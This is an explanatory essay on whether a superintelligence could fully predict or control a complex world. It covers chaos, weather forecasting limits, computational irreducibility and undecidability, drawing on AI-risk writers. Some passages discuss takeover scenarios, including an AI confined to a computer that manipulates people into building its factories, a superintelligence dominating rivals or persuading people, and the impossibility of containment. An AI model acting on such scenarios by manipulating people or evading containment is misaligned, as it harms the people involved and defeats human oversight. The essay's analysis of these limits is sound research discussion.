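# Whether a superintelligence could fully control a complex world, and whether complete predictability would end novelty

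## What full control would mean and what the dispute is about

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still subject to the laws of physics. Writers on AI disagree about how much of the world such a system could foresee and direct. Some expect it to forecast and steer most of what happens. Others hold that no intelligence could, because the weather, the behaviour of computer programs and people's reactions to forecasts cannot be fully calculated in advance. A further objection is that full control would be bad even if it were possible, because nothing new would happen any more. This dispute is separate from the question of whether humans could control the AI.

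### Laplace's intelligence

The idea of complete foresight is much older than AI. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and can do the calculations needed to predict what follows. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet did return. Laplace believed that a molecule of air follows just as regular a curve, and that it seems irregular only because of our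 ignorance. He also believed that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described.

The intelligence Laplace imagined had no power to act. Prediction means assigning probabilities to events before they happen, and control means bringing events about. Clairaut could predict a comet's path but could not change it, while a cyclist can steer through a crowd along a path she could not have predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same distinction in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that good forecasters with the same information converge on the same forecasts because there is one reality to check them against, whereas two equally good generals may be trying to bring about opposite outcomes.

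Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observe that people often assume a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. They connect this assumption to Laplace, because if the world is as regular as he thought, enough intelligence should be able to exploit that regularity anywhere. They define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily large computing power and memory, constrained only by physical law, so no weaker system could do what it cannot.

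*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a more down-to-earth definition. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must need perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper says that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because signals travel no faster than light, many experiments run only in real time, moving matter costs energy, measurements have finite precision, and some questions cannot be answered by any algorithm. Such limits are not in dispute, but the paper concedes that listing them does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could achieve particular ambitions, such as curing ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

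### Three strengths of control

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but he can predict before he gets in that the ride will end at the airport.

*Total control* would mean fixing every event in the world. On the ride, this includes the colour of each traffic light as the car reaches it, the position of every other car, and what the passenger is thinking about on the bridge. *Visualizing the Cosmic All*, a post by the Foresight Institute, criticizes the fictional model of this idea in E. E. Smith's Lensman novels. In the novels, superintelligent beings foresee, five years ahead, that a kitten will jump onto a certain man's lap in a barber's chair and jog the barber's arm.

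*Outcome control* means bringing about chosen outcomes with near certainty while leaving the details unfixed. For example, a driver must get a passenger to the terminal before check-in closes, but the route doesn't matter, so the driver can take another road if one is shut.

*Dominance* is the ability to prevail over any rival who tries to stop you. It doesn't require control over everything else. Suppose someone parks a van across the road to make the passenger miss the flight. A driver with dominance can get past the van and anything else such an opponent tries, but fog may still make them miss the flight. Dominance therefore doesn't guarantee outcomes in general, and a driver who nearly always arrives on time when nobody tries to stop her may not have it.

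How the driver works matters as much as how much she achieves. *Open-loop control* means following a plan fixed in advance, without correcting it on the way. She would drive blindfolded from a list of wheel angles and timings drawn up that morning, and would need a nearly perfect forecast of the whole journey. *Feedback control* means observing the result of each action and correcting the next one. Driving this way, with her eyes open, she needs to know only the city and the next hundred metres of road.

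An argument against total control may not rule out dominance, because a limit on forecasting usually binds both sides of a contest. If no one can predict whether there will be fog in three weeks, the better driver still has an advantage over the worse one. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* includes a faulty inference before turning to a contrary view: weather forecasts have a known limit, so an AI could not outwit people with long-range forecasts, and therefore there is no risk of a runaway AI. The premise may well be true, but it rules out only one advantage among many. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a paper in the philosophy of science, similarly argues that prediction comes in degrees, so a process that is unpredictable by the strictest standard may still be predictable by a looser one.

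*Emergence and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that weaker control is easier. It argues that keeping a whirlpool behind a rock at a diameter of 3 cm is as hard as prescribing everything the water does, because all parts of the motion depend on one another and a controller must model the whole to fix any part. The post allows that obstacles in the water would give some control without such a model, but only inexactly. Inexact control is often all that anyone wants, however, and the objection is much weaker against someone who can watch the whirlpool and move the obstacles than against someone who must calculate an exact result in advance.

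A better reason for caution about outcome control is the complexity of most goals. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) adopts the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's point that achieving a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within limits, as a body does with temperature, water and blood sugar, rather than reaching one target state. In open environments, these variables can combine in more ways than any physical computer could list and evaluate. The example of a single arrival at an airport therefore makes outcome control look easier than it usually is. A prosperous and peaceful country is also an outcome, and nobody can write down everything it requires.

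### Surprise and the two kinds of uncertainty

Forecasts fail by degrees, and a standard measure captures how badly. The surprise of an event, for a given observer, is minus the logarithm of the probability *p* that the observer's model gave it:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of surprise is the bit. Heads from a fair coin carries 1 bit, an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance carries about 10 bits, and an event the observer was certain would happen carries none.

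Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the logarithm is the right choice. Suppose a forecaster thinks one outcome has an 80% chance, and earns points equal to the probability she announced for whatever happens. If she honestly announces 80% and 20%, she earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average. If she exaggerates and announces 100%, she scores higher, averaging 0.8. If she instead loses points equal to her surprise, she loses 0.72 bits on average by announcing 80%, 0.79 by announcing 90%, and infinitely many the first time she announces 100% and is wrong. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether she treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two.

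By this measure, if left, right and straight on look equally likely to the passenger on the airport ride, each junction carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of surprise, and a route with twenty junctions carries almost 32. If he gave a safe arrival a 99% chance, the arrival carries about 0.015 bits. The same turns hardly surprise the driver, who knows the way, because an event's surprise is always relative to a particular observer.

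Some surprise comes from ignorance, as an example from Laplace shows. One of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white, and someone draws from urn C. An observer who knows only this gives black a probability of one third, so a black ball would carry 1.58 bits of surprise. If she learns that urn A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half and the surprise falls to 1 bit. If she then learns that urn B also holds white balls, she is certain the ball will be black, and the surprise is zero. The contents of the urns stayed the same throughout. Laplace thought that all uncertainty comes from ignorance in this way.

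*Irreducible surprise* is surprise that an observer inside the world could not remove with any amount of added intelligence or data. Heninger and Johnson list several sources of uncertainty, some of which better instruments or algorithms can reduce. Others can't be reduced below a minimum. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in a system's starting state, can magnify it until it affects things people care about. The Foresight Institute's post adds that a predictor inside the world is part of what it has to predict, and it can't run ahead of its own calculations because it has only its own computing power. It could commit to a fixed list of future actions, but then it could no longer respond to events.

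The words "inside the world" matter because Laplace's intelligence is given its data, while a real observer has to measure with instruments made of atoms. A world could be deterministic in every detail and still hold irreducible surprise for everyone who lives in it, so settling the old dispute over determinism would not settle this one. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. Comets once looked like signs of divine anger that followed no order, and a failed forecast does not by itself show whether the forecaster lacked data or the data could not have existed.

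### The chess engine

In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an ordinary player facing the chess program Stockfish 17 cannot foresee its moves, because that would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has, but anyone can predict that Stockfish will win. Likewise, they expect that as AIs that steer the real world become more capable, their exact actions will become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that they will reach their goals.

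The player knows the rules and sees the whole board, so she has all the data. She is still uncertain because she lacks the computation needed to work out the consequences.

Stockfish does not predict exactly which moves its opponent will choose. It needs a good answer to each reply that matters, and it calculates again after the opponent moves. It achieves its outcome against a rival without fixing the details of the game, so it has outcome control and dominance but not total control.

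The chess engine shows that outcomes can be more predictable than the steps towards them, but it is unclear how far the example applies to the world. Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information, no chance and one opponent, who must wait for a turn. Skill in chess also has a limit, since no engine can force a win from a lost position against correct play. Whether a goal in the world resembles a won game or a lost one depends on the goal.

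### Predicting an AI and an AI that predicts

A chess player tries to predict what the machine will do, whereas the question of an AI's control over the world is about how well the machine can predict everything else. People often confuse the two because both are called unpredictability.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that no human can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The argument covers only exact actions, and Yampolskiy allows that people might still be able to predict a system's goals and the general result. He also suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the change in an observer's beliefs after an observation.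 By the measure above, twenty tosses of a coin known to be fair carry 20 bits, but their Bayesian surprise is zero because they don't change the observer's beliefs about the coin.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the theory of computation to prove a related result, that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. Suppose such a procedure existed. Take any program T, and build a new program that runs T and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so the procedure could also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. The theorem rules out a method that is correct in every case. A method could still judge many particular programs correctly, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention approximate methods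 with a small error rate.

Neither result shows that a superintelligence could not predict people, markets or storms. Yampolskiy's argument applies only when the predictor is less intelligent than the system it predicts, so it does not rule out an AI that predicts humans. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues would apply even to a superintelligence if it had to judge every possible program, but steering a world seldom requires that.

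### The claims in dispute

One claim is that full control is impossible. Heninger and Johnson make the main argument for this, which is that chaos limits how well any intelligence can predict. The Foresight Institute's post adds that well-matched superintelligences could not predict one another wherever they compete.

The opposing camp claims that enough control is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a sufficiently capable AI would reach its goals by steps nobody foresaw. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay from the same circle of online forums, shifts the burden of proof to sceptics. They would have to rule out every way of altering or bypassing a chaotic system, with an argument that does not also rule out further human progress.

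These two claims are compatible if "full" means total control and "enough" means outcome control or dominance. Much of the dispute disappears once each side says which kind of control it means. The remaining question is a factual one about how many worthwhile outcomes depend on details that no one can foresee.

The last claim is that full control would be undesirable because it would end novelty, and with it the processes that depend on novelty, such as evolution, markets and science. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defends a related position. It argues that even an AI able to foresee every reaction to its own deployment should not impose outcomes alone, because open societies need procedures through which the people affected can contest a decision, and because reasonable people disagree about what is good. The paper objects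 to the loss of participation and does not claim that novelty would end.

The argument from novelty is simplest to make against total control, because total control would fix every event. If total control is impossible, defenders of the argument have to restate it for outcome control and say how many outcomes one actor could fix before too little was left for anyone else to discover.

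## How chaos limits long-range prediction

Even a simple rule can produce chaos. One such rule starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The rule involves no chance, but if two people start from numbers that differ by a millionth, the gap between their results doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. Heninger and Johnson's case against unlimited foresight depends on the claim that important parts of the world behave like this.

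### Error growth and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows on average as

δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

until it is about as large as the system allows. Mathematicians call the rate λ the *Lyapunov exponent*. For the rule above it is ln 2 per step, which means one doubling per step. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

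A forecaster who only watches cannot change λ, and the purpose of the forecast fixes Δ, so the only way to extend the horizon is to reduce δ₀ with better instruments. Making δ₀ *k* times smaller adds only (1/λ) ln *k* to the horizon, so, as Heninger and Johnson note, the gain from better measurement is only logarithmic. For the rule above, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds 3.3 steps. The next tenfold improvement adds another 3.3, though it is probably much harder to achieve.

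The formula assumes perfect equations and unlimited computing power, so a superintelligence could get closer to *T* than a weaker forecaster, but it could not pass *T* without better data.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, describes ideal billiard balls on a perfect table, where an error in angle grows tenfold with each collision. Someone who knew the first angle to one part in 10¹⁰⁰ could follow the balls for only about a hundred collisions. Outside influences shorten this drastically. The essay cites an estimate by the physicist Michael Berry that the gravity of people standing near the table makes the balls' paths uncertain after six or seven collisions.

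### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an article for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle, separated by gaps of length *L*, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance *b*. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance d*b* to the side, strikes at a slightly different angle, and d*b* = *R* cos θ dθ. Because a ball leaves a surface at the angle at which it arrived, the two outgoing paths differ in direction by 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

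d*b*₁ ≥ 2*L* dθ = 2*L* d*b*₀ / (*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) d*b*₀

since cos θ is never more than 1. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the size of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball would hit a disk in the centre, the other would miss it.

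A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can therefore predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, allows the player to predict about 12. A further thousandfold improvement would add 4.3 bounces, and doubling the number from 12 to 24 would require placing the ball to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ m, a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton.

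The calculation assumes perfectly round disks, a flat, frictionless board, collisions that lose no energy, and an exactly known starting velocity. Heninger reasons that a real machine is messier and therefore harder to predict. This is mostly right, but some of the complications make prediction easier. A real board slopes, for example, so anyone can predict that the ball will eventually roll down towards the flippers.

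Heninger also holds that atomic precision is a limit in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the velocity less certain when the position is more certain. This is too strong for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision roughly ten million times finer than an atom. A better reason to stop at the atom is that the ball and the disks are made of atoms, which vibrate with heat and offer no smoother surface to bounce off. Ten million times more precision would in any case extend the horizon only from about 12 bounces to about 22, which is still very short.

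### Weather and the two-week limit

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous in 1963 with a set of three equations, but the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from later work. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025) write in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that extrapolating from this result gave a limit of about two weeks. An error would grow about sevenfold in 14 days, which is just under three doublings.

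In 1969 Lorenz described a more severe limit. Under ordinary chaos, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount, so the horizon keeps growing, though slowly. But the atmosphere contains motions of every size, and the small ones change fastest. A tiny error first grows quickly among gusts and clouds, then spreads to larger weather systems. The smaller the error, the faster it grows at first, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and each later one half as much as the one before it, the total gain could never exceed ten days, even with almost perfect instruments. Some meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

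Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged, and more complete models give somewhat longer horizons. By one estimate from 2019, reducing errors in the starting data to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers ran the same detailed model twice from almost identical starting states. The two runs lost all resemblance after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

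Vonich and Hakim challenged these limits with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that learned to forecast from weather records for 1979 to 2015. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020 and reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of these starting times, they extended the adjustment to 32 days, and the resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

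Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. They infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable at least that far ahead, and that small-scale errors may affect these patterns less than Lorenz's argument implies.

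The evidence for this inference has since weakened. Even in the original experiment, the improved starting states reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, but reduced the error of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept the starting state the same and adjusted GraphCast itself. A correction with about 90,000 parameters, a quarter of a percent of the model's size, also cut the ten-day error by 86%. If adjusting the starting state and adjusting the model work equally well, we can't tell from the improvement which one removed the real source of error.

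In a further test, Vonich and Hakim adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%. The researchers now say they cannot distinguish meaningful correction from overfitting, in which the adjustments merely fit one particular stretch of weather, so they consider their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result uncertain.

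*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI weather forecasting, offers a more hopeful interpretation, in which the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere while certain patterns remain predictable for longer. That may be true, but so far only GraphCast has produced the month-long forecasts that support it.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

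These results also call for caution because AI weather models may lack the process that is supposed to limit forecasts. The atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors in Pangu-Weather lack the rapid initial growth seen in physics-based models. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that generate many possible forecasts from one starting state. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid growth at small scales poorly. The test used a single starting date. In three of the models, differences between forecasts at a scale of 400 km were already as large as they could get at the first step, so the clearest failure was in the fourth, NeuralGCM.

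Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models don't learn how quickly small errors grow because their training records leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the atmosphere. The models learn only how those motions affect the large-scale weather on average. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified system of Lorenz's with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well, and its errors grew at a steady rate, as in ordinary chaos. A network given every variable at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

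They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. Forecasts from the version that advances 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

A model without the butterfly effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. Vonich and Hakim can answer that they compared GraphCast with the real weather, not with another run of the same model, but the strength of that answer depends on their evidence against overfitting.

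Hassanzadeh and colleagues also give some reason to expect progress, because a forecaster can gain accuracy by ignoring details that would only add errors. A superintelligence might find much better ways to do this than people have. But even on the most favourable reading of the evidence, weather has been predicted only about a month ahead, and that required knowledge of the outcome.

### The argument of Heninger and Johnson

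Heninger and Johnson conclude from examples like these that chaos always has some uncertainty to amplify. Instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where someone has tested them, calculations involve rounding, and no system is completely isolated from its surroundings. Once forecasts fail, they argue, extra intelligence brings little benefit, because planning depends on prediction. Even an unlimited intelligence would then be only slightly better than people at some tasks.

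AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar kind of story. An AI confined to a computer says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets. This sets off a chain of events that no human could have followed, ending with someone building the factories the AI needs. AI Impacts considers such a plan ridiculous because the result would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. The objection works well against a plan that relies on one remark, with no later correction.

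The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, since detailed prediction matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are predictable in principle, and intelligence still helps somewhat in chaotic systems.

### Chaos in brains

Heninger and Johnson's most ambitious claim is that chaos makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable. Their *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviews the evidence, starting with single nerve cells. A well-studied model of the squid's giant nerve fibre can behave steadily, rhythmically or chaotically. Experiments show similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical stimulation unlike anything in a living animal. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about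 its state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

Experiments on salamander and human retinas show chaos developing in steps as a light flashes faster. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine, its response repeats only every two flashes, and above twelve, every four. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic, and people report that the light flickers. This series of doublings is a well-known route to chaos in mathematical theory.

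The evidence for the brain as a whole is less clear. Electrical recordings from the scalp show definite chaos during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only 3 to 5 seconds. But researchers disagree about whether the irregularities in recordings of normal activity are chaos or noise.

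Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* used electrodes implanted in the brains of twenty people for 3 to 12 days and found a mixture of order and chaos. Brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, and bursts of chaotic activity accompanied changes in behaviour. A computational analysis described in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) suggests that chaos could help brains calculate probabilities.

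None of this shows that atomic noise affects people's decisions. It could do so only if chaos amplified it at every level, from molecules to cells, networks and the whole brain. If one level in between were not chaotic, small variations would average out there, as they do in a computer, where a bit stays at 0 or 1 regardless of what individual electrons do. Nobody has demonstrated amplification through all these levels in a brain. AI Impacts knows of quantum effects that matter in photosynthesis and bird navigation, but of none in the human brain.

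AI Impacts nevertheless concludes that no one could completely predict or control a human brain. This is very probably true if "completely" means down to every firing of every neuron. But predicting whether someone will accept a job offer may not require that much detail, since her decision may depend on stable facts about her and on the salary.

AI Impacts argues that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the best possible simulation would stop matching it within about a second. A superintelligence therefore could not rehearse a conversation with a simulated person and expect exactly the same replies from the real one. This probably would not protect people from manipulation, because persuading someone rarely requires predicting their exact replies.

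One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article also doubts that chaos would make it harder to build a machine as capable as a brain. Brains reliably do improbable things, such as getting people to the moon, and chaos can't explain that reliability. Where a brain benefits from being unpredictable, a machine could use a random number generator instead.

### What remains predictable

Forecasters can often predict how frequently something will happen in a chaotic system even when they can't predict when it will happen next. Under the rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) at each step, nobody who measures the starting number with ordinary precision can say where *x* will be after a hundred steps. Yet from almost any starting number between 0 and 1, *x* spends one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster should therefore give a probability of one third to *x* being below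 0.25 at the hundredth step, and a superintelligence with the same measurement could not improve on that.

Forecasters can't say today whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can estimate how often it rains there in July and predict that the month will be warmer than January. Past the prediction horizon, these climate averages give better forecasts than a detailed simulation of the atmosphere. Heninger and Johnson add that it is often fairly easy to generate typical examples of a chaotic system's behaviour, and that a superintelligence might discover statistical patterns that people have missed.

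In some systems even the statistics are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson call chaos *non-stationary* if the frequencies of events change unpredictably over time. An insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn down as long as the rate of fires is stable, but if the rate drifts chaotically, past records become misleading. Chaos is *multistable* if a system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. A forecaster must then work out which pattern applies before any averages are useful, and a tiny error can lead to the wrong one. Some regularities may still survive, such as how a turbulent fluid distributes its energy between large and small eddies.

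Heninger and Johnson believe that chaos in brains is often of these harder kinds. AI Impacts still gives several reasons why people are partly predictable. Some of the relevant brain activity isn't chaotic, and some of the chaos has stable statistics. People can also use their own brains as a model of someone else's, since human brains are built alike. No one knows how much human behaviour would remain unpredictable even with all of these methods.

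### Forecasts and control

All these limits apply to a forecaster who only observes a system. Heninger points out that expert pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim carefully, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. One reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* is that an idealised table without a player can't show the upper limit of skill.

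AI Impacts accepts that a chaotic system may be controllable. Someone trying to control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to adjust the intervention daily as new errors grew. In general, corrections must be as fine as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must arrive before those disturbances grow too large. If atomic noise shaped a person's decisions, controlling those decisions would require atomic-scale corrections inside the brain. Chaos therefore limits some forecasts, but it limits control only where nobody can make corrections that are fast and fine enough.

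## Systems that cannot be computed ahead of time

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure the present exactly. Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to calculate what happens next, and for some systems that may take as many steps as the events themselves. There are also questions about the future that no general method can answer, and a forecaster inside the world must also predict itself. Mathematicians have proved versions of several of these limits, but the proofs cover less than people often assume.

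### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied one called Rule 30 since the early 1980s. Each cell is either black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its own colour *q*, its left neighbour *p* and its right neighbour *r*:

new colour = *p* XOR (*q* OR *r*)

In words, if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell copies its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Starting from one black cell on a white background, the first five rows are:

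```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

For example, the cell above the middle cell of the third row is black, and so is its right neighbour. The middle cell therefore takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour in the row above, which is also black, so the middle cell is white.

The left side of the Rule 30 pattern soon settles into regular diagonal stripes. The central column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram counts 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones in the column's first billion entries.

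Finding the *n*th cell of this column by running the rule takes about *n*² cell updates. Some automata allow a much faster method. Rule 30 adds *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* and keeps only whether the total is odd or even. Without the term *qr* it becomes Rule 150, whose pattern is regular. In the column next to the centre of that pattern, a cell is black if its row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. The twenty binary digits of one million end in six zeros, so the cell in the millionth row is white. Finding that by running the rule would take about a trillion updates.

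A process is *computationally irreducible* if no such shortcut exists, so the fastest way to find its result is to run it step by step. Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but he had no proof when he offered a $10,000 prize for each of three questions about its central column: whether it goes on forever without repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps of computation. The closest result he could report was Erica Jen's 1986 proof that no two columns can both become periodic.

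Irreducibility is hard to prove because the proof has to rule out every possible program. Wolfram found no pattern in Rule 30 using statistical tests and neural networks, but that is weak evidence that none exists. In a four-colour automaton he also describes, the central column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same colour for at least a million. A superintelligence might find a shortcut for Rule 30, or prove that none exists.

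Wolfram's claims about nature are even more speculative. He conjectures that any process that doesn't settle into a constant or repeating pattern is *universal*, meaning it can carry out any computation if set up correctly. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata, including Rule 110. Concluding that economies or brains are irreducible requires accepting the conjecture for automata and assuming it extends to natural processes.

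### What irreducibility leaves predictable

A forecaster cannot skip the steps of an irreducible process, but can stay ahead of it by running the same steps on faster hardware. If someone draws Rule 30 by hand at one row a minute, a laptop can find the thousandth row before she reaches the tenth. Staying ahead becomes impractical when the process has an enormous number of parts that all change at once, like the molecules in a storm.

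In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several ways to make Wolfram's idea precise. He finds that each rules out only predictions that cover every possible case, extend over unlimited time, or have perfect precision, standards that no scientific prediction meets.

One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns to the start. He cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns. But computer scientists have fast methods for finding routes close to the shortest, and researchers have used an amoeba to find approximate solutions to problems of this kind.

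The estimate also overstates how hard it is to find exact solutions, because it assumes that the demon checks every route. Mathematicians have used cleverer methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. No known method is fast for every map, but a salesman only needs a route for the towns he visits. Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical cases, and a superintelligence might be especially good at recognising which cases are easy.

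Another way round irreducibility is to predict less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 automata of the simplest kind. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule that the coarse cells would obey exactly from every possible starting row.

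Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Each step of Rule 128 corresponds to three steps of Rule 146 and removes one coarse cell from each end of any black stretch, so a stretch of 101 coarse cells disappears after 51 such steps. A forecaster can work this out without tracking the small-scale pattern.

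Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 automata. This is good evidence that complicated systems often have simple large-scale behaviour, but weaker evidence that irreducible ones do. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they regarded as proven irreducible, and the predictable description they found for it is trivial: the rule never produces the sequence 01010, though it may occur in the starting row. They found no coarse description for the other 16 automata, including Rule 30, and did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper.

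They also built an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict. The example is artificial, but it shows that an irreducible system can contain a predictable part worth knowing about.

A more familiar case is the air in a room, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A thermostat still works because it responds to temperature, which is an average over all the molecules. Whether irreducibility limits an AI therefore depends on whether its goals concern such averages or the details they leave out.

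### Questions that no method can always answer

Undecidability is a stricter limit than irreducibility. Someone willing to wait can always find the state of an irreducible process after a million steps, but no single method answers every case of an undecidable question correctly, however long it runs.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues about harmful programs relies on it. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. Someone could then use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption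 that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

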